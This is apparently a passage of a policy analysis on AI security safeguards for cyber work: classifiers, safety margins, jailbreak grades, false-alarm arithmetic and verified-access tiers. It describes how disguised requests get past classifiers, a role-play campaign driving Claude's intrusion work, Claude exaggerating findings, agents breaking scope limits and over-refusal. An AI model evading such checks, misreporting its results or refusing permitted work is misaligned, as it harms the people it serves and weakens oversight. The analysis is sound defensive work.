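Consistency training sometimes reduced bad behaviour that a model already had. In models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, ACT cut the misbehaviour by 55 points and BCT by 49. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen stable habits, such as agreeing with the user, and weaken erratic ones. They didn't test wrongful refusals, so it is unclear whether those are stable or erratic. The habit might be erratic if a model refuses a type of security request because of a few alarming words, but stable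 enough for training to reinforce if it refuses nearly every request of that type.

The usual selection rule keeps pairs in which the model refuses the plain request and answers the altered one. HarmBench's plain requests are harmful by design, so the refusal is right and the answer is a jailbreak. When a penetration tester makes the request, however, the refusal may be a mistake that an added line about a contract corrected. A developer who applied the rule to security requests would select these pairs too, and training on them would teach the model to refuse even when the request includes that line.

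The Fable 5 case shows that training a model to be consistent doesn't determine which answer is right. If a developer treated the request to review the code as the plain version, the model would learn to refuse the request to fix it as well. If the developer treated the request to fix the code as the plain version, the model would learn to answer both. The choice would depend on the developer's view of the work.

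Suppose a developer collects 100 such pairs of security requests, and the model was right to refuse the plain request in 70 of them and wrong in the other 30. If training worked perfectly, the model would refuse all 100 altered requests. A test that counted every answer to an altered request as a successful attack would show the attack success rate falling from 100% to 0%, but the developer would have stopped 70 jailbreaks and created 30 new wrongful refusals.

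## Classifiers that block requests before the model answers

A safeguard classifier decides which requests the model may answer. Unlike consistency training, it doesn't change the model itself. Users often run into this safeguard in security work, since nearly all the refusals by closed models in CyberDualEval came from the provider's filters.

### The path of a request

Anthropic's September 2026 account of Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening, and SC Media reported the same two stages in Fable 5 at its launch in June. Suppose a penetration tester asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a client's website. As the model processes the request, a probe (a simple detector) checks its activations for signs that the conversation concerns computer security, as it does for all traffic. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model trained for the purpose examines it,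 and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the answer.

Splitting the work between a probe and a more expensive classifier saves money. If the probe flags 50,000 conversations out of a million, the classifier runs on only those 50,000. But the classifier can't catch malicious requests that the probe misses, so if the probe flags 99.5% of malicious requests, the whole system can catch at most 99.5%.

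To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected conversations that break its rules on security work and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then added automatically generated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

The classifiers also check the model's output, so they can interrupt a task partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators who saw this happen. The article also says that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, which can't be literally true if the probe works on the model's own activations. In that case, the prompt reaches the model, but the user doesn't get the answer.

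### A notice and a weaker model

In Anthropic's own apps, the tester sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A program that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer API gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on the same fallback. The coding tool Claude Code records the change of model in a separate log, and the answer doesn't mention it.

Anthropic at first planned to give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival AI models, without telling the users. After an outcry, it dropped the plan the day after launch and said it would openly send those requests to Opus 4.8 as well, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

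A wrongful block does less harm when an honest user still gets an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. CyberScoop describes that model's security abilities as impressive but not unique, and quotes Anthropic's assessment that it was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". An attacker gets the same weaker help, and Opus 4.8 is probably easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, found that 91 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension in June cut the Fable 5 test short. But the fallback gives an attacker nothing new, since anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly.

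### Room for a disguise

A jailbreak often works by making a dangerous request look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to start blocking well before requests become dangerous, which means they also block some requests it considers harmless. It calls this range of blocked but harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

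The table illustrates this with an invented scale of apparent danger from 0 to 100. Requests that score above 60 could do real harm, and the disguise lowers any request's score by 15 points.

| Request | Score | Score in disguise | Line at 60, no margin | Line at 40, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a chain of exploits | 70 | 55 | Blocked plain, answered in disguise | Blocked both ways |
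| Find a routine flaw | 50 | 35 | Answered both ways | Blocked plain, answered in disguise |
| Fix a known bug | 20 | 5 | Answered both ways | Answered both ways |

With the margin, disguising a request still works, but only for the routine flaw. The same row shows the drawback, which is that an honest user who asks plainly for the routine flaw gets blocked while someone who disguises the request gets an answer.

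The margin protects only against disguises that lower the score by less than the margin's width. A disguise that lowered the score by 35 would get the chain of exploits past either threshold.

### Three grades of jailbreak

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the line they get:

| Grade | What the model then does |
|---|---|
| Minor | Answers requests inside the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the core dangerous ones |
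| Narrow harmful | Carries out one specific kind of dangerous task |
| Universal | Carries out a whole class of dangerous tasks |

Anthropic usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because an attack takes several different steps and the jailbreak may unblock only one. A universal jailbreak could help with all of them. The line between the two is still vague. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Anthropic and its partners were still looking for a standard definition of "universal".

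On 30 June Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including the one Amazon found. That grade is lenient for Amazon's finding, since the exploit demonstration would have been blocked under Anthropic's own categories. The finding looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak with harmless results.

Outside researchers had not found a universal jailbreak by then. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said they had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short first test, which is a reason not to give much weight to the 1,000 hours. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

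Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, both on their own and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. A harder internal test gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short task and let it rewind or start again whenever it was blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic tasks.

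### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic reports that the classifier it retrained after June 2026 has a block rate of over 99%, but only for "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure doesn't show how often the classifier blocks a different phrase that asks for the same repair, or the same phrase in a longer conversation. Anthropic's announcement also omits the number of attempts and the range of code tested. These gaps matter because this kind of jailbreak relies on small changes in wording, and a classifier trained on a known phrase can block it reliably but often miss similar ones. Similarly, the models that Gupta and colleagues trained resisted misleading hints in one position but followed them in another.

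Anthropic usually trains on many variations of each attack, and the government researchers at CAISI who tested the new safeguards thought well of them, so there is reason to expect some protection against other wordings. But neither fact shows how often the safeguards would block those wordings. Measuring that requires collecting paraphrases that the developer didn't train on and testing them.

Anthropic gave a figure for the new classifier's benefit but didn't say how much more often it flags harmless coding requests, which makes the change harder to judge.

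### A million requests

Because malicious requests are rare, a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

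| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier blocks 10,098 requests and is right about 99 of them, or slightly under 1%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is:

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

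Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of blocks that are correct to 9%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

The result also depends on who sends the requests. If the million requests came from people doing security work, and 1% of them were malicious, the original classifier would catch 9,900 malicious requests and wrongly block 9,900 honest ones, so half of its blocks would be correct. Using a probe to pick out security conversations first has a similar effect, because the second stage then receives a larger share of malicious requests than the service as a whole.

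The 9,999 wrongful blocks can still be justified. By the earlier formula for refusals, blocking the flagged requests does more good than harm if the harm prevented per attacker is more than 101 times the benefit lost per honest user. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces both the harm prevented and the benefit lost, because attackers and honest users still get an answer.

Widening the margin is harder to justify in this example because only one malicious request gets through. If it raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, it would block about 5,000 more harmless requests and stop at most one more attack.

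The case for a wide margin is stronger when attackers keep trying, although a run of blocked requests from one account is also a warning sign. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It also uses the stored traffic to find false alarms.

### Five per cent of sessions

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, which is the closest published figure to a false alarm rate. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this counts correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a measure of mistakes.

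The figure is also a share of sessions, which may each contain many requests. If the filters wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, about 5% of sessions with ten requests would include a false alarm. The figure is also an average over all users. If 2% of all sessions were security work, the filters could interrupt every one of them and the total could still stay under 5%. A penetration tester can therefore learn almost nothing from the figure about how often the filters will interrupt their own work.

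Tests on particular subjects give a better one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected the experience of several independent evaluators:

| Evaluator or test | How often the filters stepped in |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ten tests of useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and security questions | Nearly 100% |

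These also aren't false alarm rates, because test questions are harder and more technical than everyday ones, and some may have deserved a block. But most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, and the day after launch, Understanding AI's reporter lost access to Fable 5 for asking "What is protein?" The model answered the same question normally about two days after launch, which suggests that Anthropic can adjust the filters quickly.

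Anthropic made the same choice more broadly for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting many false alarms, so that it could release the model for everything else.

### Source code allowed, binaries blocked

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic made its rule for finding flaws more precise. It now lets every user search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is distributed. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that the rule will also block some honest researchers who work on binaries.

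By this rule, Fable 5.1 should accept the request to review code that Fable 5 refused in June. The new rule is better than one based on the name of the task because the classifier can detect what kind of file the user has supplied, and rewording the request doesn't change whether that file is source code or a binary. Having the source code doesn't prove good intent, since anyone can download an open-source program and search it for flaws to exploit. Requests to write the exploit are still blocked.

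Anthropic tested the classifiers on examples of harmful security work, and Fable 5.1's got the highest possible score, though a classifier that blocked everything would have too. The more useful test used real requests for help finding security flaws, which were sampled from Anthropic's traffic and sorted by a language model. In that test, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5's had. Anthropic also expects significantly fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but more than with Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at security work and has looser filters.

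### Scores for a model that testers could not reach

The filters also make AI models harder to evaluate. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers were included, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

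Despite this objection, the blended score is the one most users should care about on the day of the test, because it describes what they will get. But Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, which can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The objection is more serious for research on jailbreaks. If a harmful answer comes back, the tester has to know whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 wrote it, and in Claude Code that means searching a separate log. A study that skipped this step could report an ordinary answer from the older model as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Erdem's 42% refusal rate, which turned out to be server errors, resulted from a similar failure to check where a response came from.

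### What defenders lose

Moussouris's complaint that the June controls hurt defenders applies to the classifiers too. The best reply comes from the blogger thezvi, who argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic would not have released Fable at all without the filters, so the realistic alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time is being sent there 100% of the time. thezvi still wants Anthropic to cut the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

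This is persuasive for a novelist or an accountant, but less so for a penetration tester, whose requests Anthropic intends to block. She pays more for Fable than for Opus but gets Opus for much of her work. She is no worse off than before, because she can keep using Opus, but she gains little from the new model unless Anthropic gives her separate access as a vetted user. The retrained classifier also causes problems for some ordinary programmers who want help with a bug and have no security work in mind.

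### A bypass marked "resolved"

Outsiders find many of the ways around classifiers, which then need to be fixed. When Anthropic opened its reporting programme for Fable 5, it said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start on temporary fixes as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but made no such promise for less severe ones.

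Developers and outsiders sometimes disagree about whether there is anything to fix. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that links to an IEEE Spectrum article, relays a December 2026 claim by a security researcher who worked with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks of language models and reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". The researcher says that one of them later worked again with exactly the same prompts, and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

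The bypass seems to be old. In April 2025, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, listed Claude among the products affected by a jailbreak of the same name. If it is the same jailbreak, it had been public for about 20 months, and training a classifier on it should have been easy.

The claim is troubling but hard to assess. The Greek report doesn't name the Claude model, and its examples are about weapons and drugs, so it isn't evidence that the security classifiers on Fable 5 or its successors failed. "Resolved" could mean only that Anthropic had closed the report, or that it had fixed the problem on some models and not others. Sending the original prompts to each current model and recording which model answered would settle most of this in an afternoon. It would also be reasonable for a developer to do this before marking a report as resolved, and again with each new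 release.

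## Checking the tester outside the prompt

A model can't reliably tell a penetration tester's real contract from an attacker's forgery, and better training can't change that, because the prompt doesn't establish whether the target's owner agreed to the test. The model will respond the same way to a false claim of permission as to a true one in the same words, and inspecting the target doesn't settle the question either.

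An AI company can instead find out who a user is before the conversation starts, and relax the safeguards for that user's account. Anthropic and OpenAI both now do this for security work. Two known cases show what attackers were able to do with ordinary access.

### An espionage campaign posing as security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

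Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the group made several requests per second. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The false story helped the group get started, but Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had run before it noticed, or how often Claude refused. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to the deception, but the operators also disguised the work in other ways,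 so we can't tell from this case how much the role-play achieved by itself.

A large testing firm might also send many requests about, say, 30 organisations. If the account is anonymous, the AI company can only guess whether those organisations have agreed to be attacked. If it knows which firm holds the account, it can ask to see the contracts.

### A tool built on a four-dollar key

The second case involves a much smaller operator, a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports research on Trim by the security company Cato Networks. In March 2026, Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. In June, Trim returned with a finished product that scans websites for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 with GLM-5, a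 Chinese model that anyone can download, and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from it.

Cato's researchers could trace the tool because Trim advertised it on the forum. Most of what they report therefore comes from the seller, who had reason to exaggerate. Maor names no victims, describes no independent test of the tool and doesn't say what Anthropic did about it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the research the same day and didn't include a response from Anthropic either. Although the case is good evidence that criminals want such tools, it gives little indication of how much damage this one did.

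Trim's guide also told readers where to buy black-market Claude API keys for $4. Programs use these keys to access the model. If Anthropic cancels a stolen or resold key, the buyer can replace it for about the same price.

The spies and Trim used models open to ordinary customers, so neither needed to pass a check on security professionals. Vetted access can still help indirectly, but only if honest testers can get verified. If a tester can get the same answer through a verified account, a refusal on an ordinary account hinders her less, and the company has a better case for strict safeguards on ordinary accounts.

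### From invited partners to three tiers

Anthropic first chose the users itself. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that a later model would also work inside Anthropic's own security product, and promised a larger verification programme.

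That programme opened on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
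| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

In July, Anthropic's policy was to block penetration testing until better access controls existed, and Red Team Access is such a control. In the top tier, Anthropic allows some work on critical systems rather than having models refuse all of it, but reviews each applicant in depth with the US government.

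Individuals who apply for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts with more than a password.

Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

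Anthropic may still be unable to check this confirmation, but it comes from an organisation that Anthropic has identified and that can lose its access for lying. A person who lies in a prompt from an anonymous account risks much less.

After approving participants, Anthropic normally keeps their data and has people review automated safety flags, though some organisations are exempt from data retention. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. At every tier, it still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also bans any request with a stated malicious purpose, so wording still matters after approval.

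### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of its Daybreak security products and has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026), which introduced the tiers in August, said that both were available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, OpenAI was accepting applications from individuals only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for businesses, though a few individuals have access as exceptions.

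Blue reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Red also gives access to models that OpenAI trained for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's. It requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that an outside company, Persona, verifies each business before OpenAI makes its own assessment. Organisations with Red must also use single sign-on, which lets them control their staff's accounts centrally. Programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must normally connect from approved internet addresses.

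OpenAI makes business customers responsible for everything anyone does with their approved credentials, and generally requires them to cover other people's losses if someone uses those credentials to break the rules. OpenAI also acknowledges in its application form that the checks won't prevent all misuse. Monitoring continues after approval, and filters can still block a request or send it to another model.

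OpenAI's August announcement gives unusually clear figures on what the tiers change. The company tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as ones about getting past a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
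| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused nearly all of these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. The SudoBench tests on office work also suggested that confirming a user's permission doesn't help much if the model keeps refusing. The Blue result applies only to the most sensitive requests, and Blue may make a much larger difference to everyday defensive work.

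OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, and it measures only the model's willingness to comply. A score of 95% is good for authorised testers but alarming if anyone else has access, so the value of GPT-5.6-Cyber depends heavily on the checks users must pass before they can use it.

### The right person and the wrong system

Both programmes mainly verify who the user is. A penetration tester's permission also depends on the system, the dates and the methods in her contract, and neither company describes checking these for each job. If a verified tester hired to test a hospital's appointments website moves on to a machine on a ward, her identity is still genuine and the safeguards on her account are still relaxed. She might do this deliberately, or her agent might do it without being asked.

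OpenAI addresses part of this problem by advising customers to run security agents in isolated environments, state which systems and actions the owner has authorised, and enforce those limits with permission settings. It also encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

This kind of enforcement matters because ScopeBench found that agents often break written limits. If the hospital's tester blocks all connections from the agent to the ward machines, the agent can't reach them however it interprets the instructions. But the tester has to set up the block correctly, and a dishonest tester can leave it out. Anthropic's four break-ins during security tests began in environments that were supposed to have no internet access but had it.

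Many penetration testers mainly attack other companies' systems under contract, but both programmes assume by default that a company is securing its own. A consultant could therefore pass every identity check and still not be allowed to use the model for her main job. Anthropic requires a separate approval before a firm can use its access for clients, and the firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give the client only finished work. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but its guide for businesses excludes security services offered to outsiders. Its general help page on Daybreak directs firms that offer such services to a separate partner programme.

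### What a stolen account is worth

An identity check can keep out most attackers, but account theft can easily undo that benefit. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. The check rejects 99 of the attackers and mistakenly rejects 990 of the 9,900 honest applicants.

| | Honest | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,900 | 100 |
| Approved | 8,910 | 1 |
| In control of an approved account after 0.1% are stolen | 8,901 | 10 |

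Before any accounts are stolen, refusing an approved user does more good than harm only if the harm prevented per attacker is more than 8,910 times the benefit lost per honest user. Among the original applicants, the threshold was 99 times. If thieves then take nine approved accounts, or about 0.1% of them, the threshold falls to about 890 times. Attackers then control ten accounts that passed the check, including the nine stolen ones.

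These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why both companies focus so much on how people sign in. An approved account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, because its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic currently limits Defense Access users' API keys to seven days, and will stop allowing such keys on 15 December 2026. OpenAI's physical keys make it much harder to use a stolen password.

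Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out a remaining weakness. Requiring the physical key for every request stops automated work, because a person has to be there to use it. If a program needs the key only once, a thief who takes over the session afterwards may not need it.

The checks can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue this summer after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone ineligible.

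The requirements probably wouldn't stop a determined state, because a foreign intelligence service has the money and patience to set up a genuine-looking company or recruit someone at a real one. They would still slow it down and leave a trail of names and documents, which is more than Anthropic had when it first noticed the 2025 campaign.

### Researchers left outside

An independent researcher may do the same work as a large firm's testing team, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets her apply for the tier that permits it. At Anthropic, she can get Defense Access for malware analysis or bug bounties, but not Red Team Access for penetration tests. At OpenAI, she can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

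Where a researcher lives can count against her too. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page said that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities elsewhere or compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest researcher can't change her country's laws, and the systems she protects still need testing.

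Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that, as a wider consequence, AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Early choices can last, since Anthropic is moving Glasswing's existing members into its top tier without a new review for current models, while newcomers must go through the joint review with the US government. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it wants to admit more organisations in the United States and abroad, and that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge.

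No programme of this kind covers models with downloadable weights. Anyone can run these models on their own or rented computers, so the developer has no account to verify, monitor or close. Trim's guide recommended Chinese models, including an uncensored version of GLM-5, for work that Claude refused. An identity check therefore keeps unverified users only from what a closed model can do better than the best open one.

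### Complaints and replies

Security researchers complained throughout 2026 that these restrictions hurt the wrong people. Moussouris, who had opposed the export controls in June, wrote after Fable 5 returned in July that the safeguards were still slowing defenders. She argued that the export controls had inconvenienced Chinese AI developers without slowing them. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, warns that security teams can't risk a model refusing in the middle of their work. It advises them to record how often their models refuse and to plan how to keep control of their own operations.

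Moussouris's stronger claim, that restricting the models does nothing to impede attackers, is harder to accept. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in 2025, and Trim built a tool around Claude and treated open models mainly as a fallback. Both presumably thought the closed model was worth the trouble. It may only have been more convenient, but a restriction would still hinder them somewhat. The real disagreement is over how much restrictions hinder attackers compared with defenders, and nobody has published figures for both.

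Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by training a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it said addressed feedback from researchers whom its previous security model had persistently refused. Anthropic responded with its three tiers. It says it is still reducing mistaken blocks and warns approved users that permitted work may still be refused in the meantime.

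Complaints about the checks have had less effect. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's identity check but failing OpenAI's verification. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose, but the company's rules at the time also gave rejected applicants little help. In August, they allowed no retries or appeals. By late November, some applicants could try again, but support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

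Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with better evidence. It aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. A tester whose contract starts before Anthropic answers could have to begin work without access, just as if the application had been rejected.
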